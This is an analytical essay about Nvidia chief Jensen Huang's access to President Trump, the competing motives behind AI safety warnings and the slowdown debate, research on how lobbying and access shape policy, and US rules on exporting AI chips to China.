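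Huang deserves more credit when he says things that could cost Nvidia money, such as his remark to Ezra Klein about shutting down labs. The labs are Nvidia's customers, and Nvidia owns part of some of them. But the remark is less costly to Nvidia than it sounds, because hardly any lab would ever meet his condition for closing it.

### Do the labs have ulterior motives?

Huang makes a similar charge against the lab leaders who warn of catastrophe. He told CBS that their claims made no sense to him and that "they must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*), though he then said he didn't know what their motives were. His inference is weak because people can sincerely believe things that make no sense to him, and because Hinton, who doesn't run a lab, shares much of the lab leaders' worry. In April, Huang had attributed some chief executives'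 warnings about jobs to a "God complex" (The National's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang blames CEOs with 'God complex' for AI stigma*). Such arrogance would make the warnings less reliable, but a person with a God complex may well believe his own warnings.

Huang did suggest one specific motive on CBS, saying that the labs were asking "to be relieved of the laws we do have". This claim has some merit, because a joint slowdown raises an antitrust problem. But Hong reported that Dario Amodei has also proposed having independent evaluators check labs against common safety standards, which would add to what labs have to do.

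The labs may also want to impress investors. In November, Anthropic filed an amended S-1, the document a company submits before selling shares to the public. A lab whose product sounds powerful enough to threaten humanity may look like a good investment. But investors don't usually like to hear that a company wants to improve its products more slowly, or that governments may need to restrict them. It is hard to say which effect is stronger.

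Safety rules could also protect large labs from smaller competitors. To take invented figures, if testing a model cost $50 million, a lab with annual sales of $20 billion would spend 0.25% of its sales on the test, while a start-up with sales of $100 million would spend half. A government can avoid most of this disparity by applying the rules only to frontier models, so an official could learn something about a lab's motives by asking whether it would accept that exemption for smaller rivals.

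This motive doesn't fit everyone who supports a slowdown. Amodei called for one in an essay on 12 September, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, endorsed it along with Altman and Musk, according to Samrat X and Sharma. Their companies compete, so they can't all be in the lead. A slowdown that preserved the current order would hurt those behind, unless they hoped to catch up while the leader waited. But all four companies might like to spend less on the race, and a joint slowdown would let them do so without losing ground.

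Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose resignation started the September debate, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", which seems unlikely to have been meant as publicity for either company. Amodei responded that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and then published his essay. The timing fits either a sincere response or an attempt to limit the damage from an embarrassing resignation.

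Huang's own views count against the idea that the labs are stirring up fear to make money. In July he worried that frightened companies would avoid using AI. If he is right, Anthropic and OpenAI lose customers because of the warnings, and would profit only if they gained something worth more than the lost sales. They might, but Huang hasn't said what they would gain.

The labs' actions are better evidence than their statements. Both companies are giving up revenue by keeping their strongest models off the market. This isn't proof of sincerity, since a lab may hold a model back for ordinary commercial reasons, such as the cost of running it. Even if Amodei is sincere, he still has a stake, so his unsupported claim that the danger is grave deserves less weight, for the same reason that Huang's claim that there is no danger does.

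### Hinton's own stake

Hinton has less obvious reasons to shade his advice, though he has also invested in AI. In May 2023 he told an MIT Technology Review conference that he would keep his investment in Cohere, a Canadian company that builds language models. If he still has it, a slowdown that hurt AI companies generally could cost him money, which would make his warnings slightly more credible.

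He announced his departure from Google the same month. He wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and added that Google had acted very responsibly. Leaving removed one conflict of interest, but he has others that don't involve money. His warnings have made him one of the best-known critics of AI, so it would be embarrassing for him to say now that he was wrong.

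### Advice from people with a stake

A government that wants to understand frontier models can't ignore everyone with a financial stake in them, because most people who know these systems well work for the companies that build or supply them. Academics may depend on those companies for funding or computing power, and officials may hope to work for them later. Disclosing financial interests helps, but officials still have to decide whom to believe.

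If one adviser puts the chance of extinction at 0% and another at 10%, an official who settles on 5% gives both a reason to exaggerate next time. It is better to ask each adviser what evidence would change their mind. Huang told CBS that "we should go as fast as we can, but not faster than we should", which nobody could disagree with. An official could ask him what test result would show that the labs were going faster than they should, and ask Amodei what result would show that they could safely speed up.

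Huang, Amodei and Hinton all want somebody independent to check the labs' work, although they disagree about what the law should require. Because they have opposing interests, an official can trust this shared advice more than advice that only one of them gives. The official should still check who would choose and pay the auditors, because Huang and Amodei might both be happy for the labs to do so, which would give the auditors a conflict of interest too.

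Huang and Amodei's quarrel also tends to hide their shared interest in continuing AI development. Nvidia sells chips to the labs and owns shares in some of them, and all of these companies would lose enormously if development stopped for good. An official who heard only from them could hear a debate about speed without ever hearing a serious case for stopping. For that, the official would have to invite people who don't earn their living from AI.

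## How close is Huang to Trump?

Trump says he once had no idea who Huang was. At an AI summit in Washington on 23 July 2025, he recalled discussing Nvidia's share of the chip market with an adviser and proposing to break the company up (Nolan, 2025, *Trump says he wanted to break up Nvidia*). "What the hell is Nvidia?" he remembered asking. "I've never heard of it before." He said he then got to know Huang, "and now I see why". Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was in the audience, and Trump invited him to stand up.

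Trump is the only source for this story, and he didn't say when the conversation took place. He also said he dropped the idea because he found it was "not easy in that business" to create competition for Nvidia, which would have been true whoever ran the company. The story is therefore weak evidence that Huang talked him out of anything, though it is better evidence that by July 2025 Trump liked people to know that he and Huang got on.

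### Dinner, the White House and Air Force One

Huang dates the relationship to a dinner in 2025. He told the Associated Press, in the interview Boak wrote up, that he was in Florida to receive an award when Trump told him to "drop by for dinner" at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's home and private club. He went with his wife and found Trump charismatic and full of questions. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, has complained that Huang would not testify to a Senate committee but had time for a "$1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago". She may have meant a different dinner. If she meant this one, the invitation was less casual than Huang made it sound, and other rich people could have bought a place there too.

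Their later meetings are better documented. A photograph in Tangermann (2026), *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting*, shows the two men shaking hands at the White House on 30 April 2025, after Huang spoke at an event about investing in America. Huang met Trump there again in July 2025, shortly before the administration eased its limits on chip sales to China. The New York Times, which Nolan cites, described months of lobbying in which Huang also testified before Congress and worked closely with David Sacks, who was then Trump's AI adviser.

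By 20 September 2026, The News International had counted six public appearances by Trump and Huang together in Trump's second term, including visits to Saudi Arabia, the United Kingdom and China. Boak reported in June that Trump insists on Huang joining him on foreign trips, and that he had Air Force One pick Huang up in Alaska on the way to his state visit to China. The two appeared together again in the East Room of the White House on 29 September, according to a photo caption in Hindustan Times' *Trump feared China would 'hire' Jensen Huang* (2026).

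Six appearances together in twenty months are not many, but they are the best-documented facts about the relationship because photographers and other guests were there. They show that Huang can get into the same room or plane as the president, but not what the two men discuss or how often they talk in private.

### Calls in the middle of the night

Huang's best-known statement about his private conversations with Trump comes from the same Associated Press interview, on 16 June 2026 in Sherman, Texas, before a groundbreaking at a factory. He said that since they met, Trump had talked to him only about creating jobs, rebuilding American industry, protecting national security and "winning". He added that Trump "calls me in the middle of the night" to discuss one of these topics.

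Huang is the only source for the night-time calls. He had a reason to mention them, because investors and customers may be reassured to hear that the president phones Nvidia's chief executive. Trump also benefits if voters think the most successful man in the industry is on call for him. Phone records could confirm when the calls took place, but not what either man said.

Huang's list of topics leaves out the dangers of AI, but he probably didn't mean it to be complete. "National security" and "winning" could both cover an argument that safety rules would help China overtake the United States. If the list was complete, Huang and Trump had never discussed whether AI could escape human control as of three months before Hinton's NDTV interview, and Trump must have got his opinion on that from someone else.

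The interview also showed a limit to Huang's access. Trump had recently talked about the possibility of the government owning shares in AI companies so that the public would get part of the profits. Huang doubted the idea and said he hadn't "had a dialogue with them about that". He was evidently not consulted, even though the plan could have affected some of Nvidia's most important customers. On this question Trump sounded less like Huang than like Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had proposed a similar idea.

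Huang's testimony to Congress is stronger evidence than the interview. On 1 December he answered questions under oath for two House committees, which released the transcript three days later. He named Trump and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as his two main contacts in the administration, according to Mollman (2026), *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony*. When investigators asked whether he and Trump were close, he questioned how to define a close relationship, then called theirs "respectful" and said, "Whenever he calls I'm at his service." He added that he would be just as available to lawmakers.

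By then Huang had good reason to play down the relationship. Lawmakers were investigating whether advanced chips had reached China and how well the administration was enforcing its export controls, so his friendship with the president had become awkward for both of them. He still named Trump as a main contact, which makes his testimony more convincing than what he told a reporter in June, when being close to Trump mostly helped him.

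Huang also told the committees that he couldn't recall whether he had deleted his text messages with Trump and Lutnick. Any copies still on someone's phone might show what Huang advised and when. Without them, anyone reconstructing that advice will depend heavily on the memories of people who have their own interests to protect.

In both accounts, Trump calls Huang. That gives Huang less control over what they discuss than he would have if he made the calls, although his lobbying in 2025 shows that he doesn't only wait for Trump to contact him.

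### The call at the All-In Summit

On the morning of Monday 14 September 2026, Huang, still chief executive, was halfway through an onstage interview at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles when Trump phoned him. The hosts of the All-In podcast, a group of investors that includes Sacks, run the event. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit*, reported that Huang put the president on speakerphone, and Trump joked that a man who could design the world's most complex chip couldn't work out how to use speakerphone.

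Trump then dismissed the warnings about AI, saying, "The robots will not be taking over," and, "The whole thing is a hoax." He argued that opposition to AI helped people who wanted it to fail, and suggested that those people might be political opponents or the Chinese. Huang replied, "We're not going to let that happen, sir," and the crowd applauded.

Trump also used the call to promote data centres. The Straits Times reported that he criticised states that refuse to permit them, said data centres make people and states wealthy, and called AI "the oil of the next 20, 25 years". Huang agreed and said Trump had seen through the complexities of the issue.

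But at the same event, Huang praised Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic. He said Coxon had shown courage in voicing his concerns and that organisations should take whistleblowers seriously. He also argued that the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety.

Huang could think Coxon was both brave and mistaken without contradicting himself. His praise is harder to reconcile with Trump's word "hoax", which implies that somebody is lying. If Coxon was sincere, at least part of the alarm was too. None of the reports mentions Huang pointing this out to Trump. Few executives would correct a president in front of a cheering audience, so his silence is weak evidence of what he tells Trump in private. But it suggests that Trump can't count on him to object in public.

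The call came two days after Dario Amodei published his essay proposing a slowdown. Worried investors were selling technology shares that day, and Nvidia's fell 3.4%. Trump was therefore defending Huang's side of the argument, and Nvidia, at a bad time for both. Stanciuc notes that Trump had already dismissed fears of extinction, so he didn't get that opinion from anything Huang said on stage.

The event was filmed, so there is little doubt about what was said. It is less clear how spontaneous the call was. Trump may well have known that Huang was on stage at an event co-hosted by Trump's former adviser, and if so, the call was partly a performance. Even then, it shows that Trump wanted to be seen as Huang's friend, and presidents don't usually interrupt an executive's interview to agree with him.

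### Eleven days out of office

On 12 November Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director, effective immediately, following the reports of affairs. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive, and Harvey Jones became the board's first chair. The board began looking for a permanent successor.

Trump was mild in public at first, saying on 16 November that he "would not mind" if Nvidia took Huang back (CBS News, *Trump says he "would not mind" if Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang*). Huang did not join Trump on that month's trip to China. But Madhani and Rugaber (2026), in *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back*, reported that Trump had started manoeuvring behind the scenes almost as soon as Huang resigned. The headline of CNA's *Inside the 'war room' that lobbied Donald Trump* (2026) refers to a group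 of Huang's allies who pressed the president to bring him back.

Jones told investors on Nvidia's 17 November earnings call that the board did not intend to reinstate Huang. On Sunday 22 November, Trump wrote on Truth Social that a return "would be the best thing for the Company" (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Trump told CNBC that he spoke to Huang that night (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump Spoke to Nvidia Board About Jensen Huang*). The board met late the same evening, and by Monday morning Huang had regained all three of his positions.

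Trump took the credit. "I spoke to them," he told CNBC. "And I convinced them." ABC News' *'I made the deal'* (2026) reports that he added the words in its title and said he had spoken to directors "directly and indirectly". It is unclear how directly he spoke to them. According to Tangermann, Semafor reported that he dialled into the board meeting and chastised the directors. Gioino (2026), in *'Totally involved'*, reported that Trump said only that he was "represented" there.

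Trump also speaks carelessly about Huang. Nvidia had said that Huang resigned, but in the interview transcript reprinted in ChinaTechNews.com's *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026), Trump says that "maybe" the board had forced Huang out, then "probably so", and then that this is "actually what did happen". In the same answer, he says he doesn't know the board members, except perhaps one.

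Nvidia's account of Huang's return did not mention Trump. It said that the directors voted unanimously after a series of meetings with Huang had satisfied them about his candour and ability to lead. It also said that input from "senior levels of the United States government" had made the board confident he posed no risk to national security. An independent committee was, and still is, investigating reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted him. In the announcement, Huang thanked the board, his staff, shareholders, industry leaders and his family, but not the president.

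So Nvidia confirms that the government gave an assurance about security, but not that Trump persuaded anyone. Madhani and Rugaber provide some other support for the administration's role, reporting that Vice President JD Vance, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent all helped to persuade the board. They relied on one unnamed person familiar with the matter for their account of Vance's efforts over the final weekend.

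The directors had other reasons to change their minds. Nvidia's shares had fallen sharply, and Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, reported that Elon Musk and many other technology figures had lobbied for Huang. The financial analyst Dan Ives said the board "had no choice". Perhaps it would eventually have taken Huang back without Trump. But the directors could hardly rehire a man at the centre of a security scandal without knowing whether the government would object, and only the administration could tell them. So Trump probably did make a difference, at least to how quickly Huang returned, even if "convinced" is too strong.

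### Friendship or self-interest

Both Republicans and Democrats criticised Trump for intervening, so the intervention is better evidence of his regard for Huang than his compliments, which did him no political harm. In late November he called Huang "absolutely fine" (Sinkewicz, *Trump doubles down on support for Nvidia CEO amid national security concerns*, 2026) and then "the greatest ever in that business" (Hindustan Times, *Trump praises Jensen Huang as ‘the greatest’*, 2026). On 4 December he defended Huang again on Fox News, though he conceded that Huang may have deserved the tough questions senators had asked him the day before.

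Affection is only one explanation. Trump has tied his economic record to AI and watches the stock market closely. He told CNBC that the sell-off had "probably" affected his thinking, though less than long-term considerations had. He also said he feared a Chinese company would hire Huang. Huang had donated to the ballroom Trump is building at the White House.

Trump also has money at stake. Madhani and Rugaber put his Nvidia holdings at between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025, up from at most $1.3 million a year earlier. Nvidia's shares rose about 34% on the day Huang returned. On holdings of that size, such a rise would be worth between $4 million and $20 million. The White House says that outside institutions run the portfolio using computer models that track indexes, and that Trump has no say in the trades. He could still know that he would gain if the shares recovered.

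When Trump explained on CNBC why Huang mattered, he talked about chips. He said Huang had "other chips in his brain that nobody else knows about" and that "we have to protect our geniuses". He was praising Huang as a designer and businessman. Nothing he said in the interview shows that he trusts Huang's judgment on other subjects, such as whether AI is dangerous, though he may, given how much he admires him.

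The rescue may also have given Trump more influence over Huang. Huang now owes his job at least partly to Trump, which gives him a reason to avoid telling Trump things he doesn't want to hear. The rescue happened two months after Hinton's remark, so Hinton can't have based his warning on it, but it does support his view that Trump listens to Huang.

### Other people with the president's ear

Huang competes with many others for Trump's attention, including Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos. The News International quoted Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, on why Huang does better: "Trump loves winners, and Jensen is really good at speaking his language." This is Hammond's informed opinion. A fair comparison would require counting each executive's calls and meetings with Trump, and Huang's six public appearances mean little without the same count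 for Zuckerberg, Bezos and Musk.

A rougher comparison comes from September, when the heads of four companies that train frontier models supported slowing down, but Trump publicly sided with Huang, who sells them chips. This suggests Huang has special standing, though Trump may have phoned him because he was the one famous executive Trump knew would agree. In that case, Huang's access resulted partly from their existing agreement.

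These camps are not fixed. Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September and lobbied for Huang's return in November, so other executives can value Huang as the head of Nvidia without accepting his view of the risks. Trump could likewise keep Huang close for chips and jobs while getting his opinions about AI safety from somebody else.

Sacks is the other obvious candidate for influence over Trump's AI policy, which he helped shape as the White House's AI adviser in 2025. Trump appointed Huang to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology in March 2026, but Huang has never held a White House post like Sacks's. Sacks had left that job by September 2026, but The News International reported that he was still echoing Huang's argument that the recent AI incidents had done no harm. Trump has therefore been able to hear much the same case from both men, and might have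 heard most of it even if he had never met Huang. That makes it difficult to tell whose access mattered.

A White House adviser normally has a regular place in meetings and helps draft orders, while a businessman on an advisory council does not. Huang depends more on the president or a cabinet secretary taking an interest. But he named Trump and Lutnick as his main contacts, not anyone on the White House's AI staff, so he doesn't need an adviser to pass on his views. Lutnick's department also issues the licences for exporting Nvidia's chips. Huang can therefore speak directly to the two officials who matter most to his sales in China, whatever his standing on AI safety.

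## How can access to a president change policy, and how would we know?

By May 2025, a trip with Trump or a visit to the Oval Office had become as routine for business leaders as speaking at a conference, according to AP's *Trump drafts America's business titans to burnish his image* (2025). These executives want different things, so they can't all be getting what they want. To judge whether Huang is, it helps to know how a conversation with a president can lead to a decision and what evidence that would leave.

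### What access is worth

The clearest evidence about access comes from Congress. In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, asked 191 members of the House of Representatives for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. Everyone who wanted to attend had donated to political campaigns. In Kalla and Broockman's experiment, reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), the group told a randomly chosen third of the offices that the visitors were donors and told the rest that they were "local constituents".

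When an office knew that the visitors were donors, they met the member or the chief of staff 12.5% of the time, against 2.4% when it didn't. They met some senior person 18.8% of the time, against 5.5%. The share of offices that granted any meeting was much closer, at 48% and 43%, so knowing that the visitors were donors mostly affected how senior a person they met. The counts are small, with 8 of 64 offices meeting donors at the highest level and 3 of 127 meeting constituents at that level, but chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. Because the offices that knew were chosen at random, the gap also can't come from donors giving money to politicians who already liked them, the usual problem with research on this subject.

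The experiment provides much less evidence about influence. Nine members signed on to the bill during the study, the same proportion from each group, and several had never answered the request for a meeting. Nine is too few to show whether the meetings had any effect, and Kalla and Broockman leave the question open.

*All the President's Friends* (Brown and Huang, 2020) used White House visitor logs to find 2,401 meetings between executives of large and mid-sized American companies and federal officials from 2009 to 2015. (Jiekun Huang is a finance professor, not Nvidia's Jensen Huang.) From the day before a meeting to ten days after it, the company's shares rose about 0.38% more than expected, or $380 million for a company worth $100 billion. The gain was 0.51% for companies that had given more to Barack Obama's campaign than to his opponent's, and 0.27% for the rest. After Trump won the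 2016 election, shares of companies that had had access to Obama's White House did about 0.7% worse over three days than those of similar companies.

Executives might simply visit when their business is going well. In an earlier version of the research, which CFO reported, cancelled visits brought no significant gain, and the effect came mainly from meetings with the president and his top aides. This only partly answers the objection, because a visit may fall through for the same reason that a deal does. Brown and Huang also found that, compared with similar companies without access, companies won more government contracts after their visits and apparently got gentler treatment from regulators.

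Access to a president seems to be worth money to companies on average. But winning a contract for one company is very different from changing national AI policy, and an average over hundreds of companies can't show what Jensen Huang has achieved. The research would also be hard to repeat for Trump. Financial Advisor's *Visiting the White House Can Boost Your Stock Price* pointed out that a thorough study of his visitors would be impossible because his first administration had stopped publishing the visitor logs.

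### What the president hears

The most obvious way to influence a president is to tell him things he can't check. Few politicians can judge for themselves whether a lab has its models under control. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) urges caution about hasty regulation partly because politicians depend on self-interested technology companies for expertise.

There is little evidence that expert information changes politicians' minds. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2024) ran four field experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures and found no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise affected the positions legislators took in public. A president deciding about AI may be easier to sway than a state legislator, particularly if he has no settled view and hears from few people who could contradict whoever is advising him. Still, the result is a reason not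 to assume that politicians who listen to an expert will agree.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments that people and organisations sent to federal agencies in 40 consultations related to AI. Comments from businesses contained less evidence than comments of the same length from other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited more research and law. We can learn little from these public comments about a private call, where a company can make its case without citing anything.

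If Huang had influenced Trump this way, officials might repeat a figure or phrase that Huang used first. A shared mistake would be stronger evidence, because two people rarely arrive at the same wrong number independently. Researchers can already look for borrowed wording in agency rules. *DOCKET* (2026) examined 1,000 pairs, each consisting of a public comment and a provision that the agency had changed or added before finishing the rule. A language model judged that the agency had adopted the comment's wording in 13.8% of the pairs and rejected the comment's suggestion in 35.4%. A human checker confirmed four-fifths of the apparent borrowings, or about 11% of all pairs. Even in those cases, the agency could have borrowed the words for something it had already decided to do.

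An adviser can also influence a president by affecting which problems he thinks about. In early 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts about how the industry influences policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Agenda-setting came up in 15 of 17 interviews, more than any other method, and companies withholding or selecting information came up in nine. The experts described companies telling officials that regulation would lose an "AI arms race" with China, or moving a discussion into technical details where the companies know most. These counts show what experts notice, which may differ from what works. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), found 249 cases of suspected corporate capture in 100 news articles about AI summits and the EU's AI law. Claims such as "regulation stifles innovation" were among the most common. Companies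 make this argument often, but counting it doesn't show that it persuaded any government.

A president who hears about AI only in connection with jobs and China may never consider a safety rule, let alone reject one. That makes agenda-setting hard to detect. Briefing papers and guest lists could show that a problem was missing from Trump's meetings while his officials were worrying about it elsewhere. But the problem might also have been missing because he had already heard about it and wasn't interested.

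### Help for an ally

Both routes assume that the adviser has to change what the president thinks. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, start from the fact that lobbyists spend most of their time with politicians who already agree with them. This is strange if lobbyists are trying to change minds or buy votes. The price of votes also seems too low, since one study they discuss found farm groups buying votes on a 1985 bill for about $180 in extra contributions.

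Their explanation is that politicians support more causes than they have time to work on. A lobbyist provides research, draft speeches and information about how others will vote, and the politician then does more of what he already wanted to do, without changing his opinions. An office might have 100 hours of staff time a week and spend ten of them on AI. If a lobbyist does ten hours of the office's AI work, the office may divide the time it saves among all its causes in the same proportions as before, so AI gains only one hour. But usually the lobbyist's help is useful only if the staff also put in some work. If the lobbyist adds an hour for each hour the staff spend on AI, each staff hour produces two hours of work on AI but only one on anything else, which gives the staff a good reason to spend more of their time on AI.

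Hall and Deardorff were writing about Congress. A president has far more staff, but his own attention is just as scarce, and Huang can offer him ready arguments and the backing of a famous name. If this makes Trump act sooner or go further than he would have, it is influence, even though Trump agreed with Huang from the start. Showing that Trump already disliked AI regulation therefore wouldn't rule out Huang's influence. Evidence for it would be that Trump kept his old opinion but, after contact with Huang, suddenly did more to act on it or defended the policy in much more detail.

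Admiration might work differently from help for an ally. Status came up in seven of the interviews in the study by Wei and colleagues, and one expert thought that elected officials echo an executive's views because they want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". If so, the politician's opinion should change after he gets to know the executive. Interviews and speeches from before they met could help distinguish the two, if the politician discussed the subject in them.

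### Favours

A businessman can also give a president something he wants, such as money or good publicity, and get a decision in return. Trump's first term provides unusually good evidence about this. When his administration put tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, importers could ask for exemptions. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,022 approved requests with 5,993 rejected ones.

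The average chance of getting a tariff exemption approved was 14.6%. That chance was 3.94 percentage points higher for companies whose donations to Republicans were one standard deviation higher (a common measure of variation). The same increase in donations to Democrats reduced it by 3.40 points. The donations dated from the 2016 election cycle, before the tariffs existed, so companies were probably not donating to get exemptions. Lobbying can work by giving officials better information, but it is hard to see why donating to Democrats would make a company's information worse. Fotak and colleagues conclude that the administration was rewarding friends and punishing opponents, although requests that met the official criteria also did better.

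They found no such link in the separate programme for steel and aluminium tariffs, which the Commerce Department ran and an inspector general monitored. Outside oversight may have made favours harder to give. The programmes differed in other ways too, so this is only a plausible explanation.

Evidence of a favour would be a decision made around the time of a gift that the government's stated reasons explain poorly. The evidence would be stronger if the government refused a rival that had an equally good case but had given nothing. Huang's donation to Trump's ballroom is therefore relevant, but by itself it doesn't show that he got anything in return. Favours are easier to trace when they benefit one company, as an exemption or a contract does. A refusal to regulate AI benefits so many companies that it would be difficult to tie to a particular donor.

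### Stopping a proposal late

Someone who can phone the president can wait until an order is almost ready and then object, without having followed the months of drafting. Blocking an order this way takes less effort than getting a new policy adopted, because he needs to persuade only one person and the existing policy stays in place if he succeeds.

Wei and colleagues found little sign of anything like this in 2024. Deliberate obstruction came up in only one interview, and that concerned the slow work of standards bodies. But the United States had hardly any AI regulation to obstruct at the time, and experts outside the White House might not know about a call that stopped a draft policy.

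Blocking a policy late could leave a very clear record, with a draft, a signing date, a phone call and a cancellation. But the timing alone might not show that the call caused the cancellation, because other opponents often object at the last minute too, when they first see the text. If Huang talked Trump out of an idea before anyone wrote it down, there might be no record at all, so counting only the known cases could underestimate how often this happens.

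### Three tests of influence

Tran and colleagues repeat political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule can match what a group wants without the group having captured the regulator. They also cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text, so public credit doesn't prove influence either. An official who praises Huang's advice may likewise not have acted on it.

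A decision that Trump reversed soon after talking to Huang would be much better evidence, because the original decision shows what Trump was going to do otherwise. This test requires the dates of the decision, the conversation and the reversal, and a check on what else happened in between. Aides may have invited Huang because the reversal was already under way and they had good news for him. Frequent contact also makes coincidences likely. If Trump spoke to Huang once a fortnight, about half of his decisions would come in the week after a conversation even if Huang had no influence.

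It also matters what everyone else was telling Trump. If his cabinet and other advisers all wanted the same policy as Huang, Trump would probably have adopted it anyway. A policy that most of them opposed is harder to explain without Huang, though a president can overrule his advisers for his own reasons. It is hard to find out what they said in private. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that publicly support AI regulation are much less supportive in private. The heads of the big labs called for a slowdown in September, but their lobbyists may have told the White House something different.

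Finally, a fair account has to include Huang's defeats. Fotak and colleagues could measure the effect of donations only because they had the rejected requests. With only the approved ones, they would have found plenty of donors but couldn't have known whether donors did better than anyone else. Suppose that Huang got six of the ten things he asked for. That would be impressive only if other executives got fewer, say two out of ten, for similar requests.

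Huang's defeats are also useful evidence because they show that he asked for things Trump didn't already want to give. An adviser who never loses may be persuasive, or he may ask only for what the president would have done anyway. Nobody has to disclose a private request that failed, so any list of Huang's defeats is likely to be too short.

### How much agreement and reversals prove

As with Huang's assurance that AI is safe, the strength of the evidence depends on how much likelier it is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, for illustration, that Huang has influenced Trump's AI policy in 100 of 200 possible worlds. Suppose also that the two men agree in 90 of those worlds and in 70 of the other 100, since both gain from an AI boom anyway. They then agree in 160 worlds, and Huang has influence in 90 of these, so learning that they agree should raise the probability of influence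 from 50% to only 56%.

Now suppose that Trump reverses a decision after meeting Huang in 40% of the worlds with influence and in 10% of those without. There are 50 worlds with such a reversal, and Huang has influence in 40 of them, which makes the probability 80%. A search that finds no reversal counts against influence, though less strongly. The same assumptions give these results for people who start with different opinions:

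| Probability of influence at the start | After learning that the men agree | After finding a reversal that followed a meeting | After a thorough search finds no such reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 50% | 14% |
| 50% | 56% | 80% | 40% |
| 80% | 84% | 94% | 73% |

Later joint appearances add very little evidence, because two men who agree in May will probably still agree in June, whoever had the idea first. Treating six appearances as six independent agreements would raise the probability from 50% to 82%, which overstates the evidence.

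The 80% estimate also assumes that reversals are rare when Huang has no influence. If Trump often changes his mind and often talks to Huang, a reversal might follow a meeting in 30% of the cases where Huang has no influence, instead of 10%. The probability of influence would then be 57%, only slightly higher than the estimate based on agreement alone.

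## Has Huang's access changed US rules on selling AI chips?

Chip exports are the best case for these tests because Nvidia has asked the government for specific permissions since early 2025, and the government's decisions are dated and include several refusals.

Chips affect the pace of AI because a lab with fewer of them must train a smaller model or wait longer. A training run that takes three months on 100,000 chips would take about six on 50,000. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and the memory those chips need is also scarce, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The US government can therefore do a lot to slow AI abroad. In 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to sell China some of the most powerful chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department,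 issues the licences.

### Biden's diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for chip sales, with countries sorted into tiers. Nvidia publicly attacked it at once. Huang spoke at the White House on 30 April, and on 13 May BIS announced it would not enforce the rule. Companies would have had to start complying two days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

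Nvidia got what it wanted, but so did many others. The same law firm's later alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes protests from the industry and from American partners and allies. Trump had also scrapped Biden's main AI order on his first day in office, so he probably didn't need Huang to turn him against another Biden rule.

### The H20

Nvidia made the H20 chip weak enough to sell to China under the older rules. In April 2025 the administration was preparing to restrict it anyway. NPR reported on 9 April that the White House had dropped the plan after Huang went to a dinner at Mar-a-Lago. That same day the government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for chips and parts it could no longer use.

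If NPR was right, Huang won Trump over but lost his support within days. Otherwise, the dinner achieved nothing. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) describes the restriction as leverage in Trump's tariff fight with China, and Huang was unlikely to persuade him to give that up over dinner.

Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July, and four days later Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licences for the H20. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, objected, as did several former security officials. Others besides Huang had also pushed for the change. Lutnick said the administration had made the licences part of its talks with Beijing over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed.

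The licences came in August, two days after Huang visited the White House again. On 11 August Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20% of Nvidia's revenue from the sales in return for the licences, and had agreed to 15% when Huang asked for that instead. Trump's account is the clearest evidence of Huang changing a decision by talking to him, because Trump named his own starting figure. The change was small, worth $50 million on every billion dollars of sales, and 20% may only have been an opening bid.

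AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, agreed to pay the same share on its own chip for China. Critics pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The deal raised little money, because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth in the quarter ending in October 2025, and 15% of that is about $7.5 million.

### No to Blackwell

Huang also wanted to sell China a scaled-down version of Blackwell, then Nvidia's newest generation of chips. Trump said he would discuss Blackwell with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, at their summit in South Korea on 30 October 2025. Afterwards he said they had talked about chips but not Blackwell. The Wall Street Journal reported a few days later that Lutnick, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had all advised him against it.

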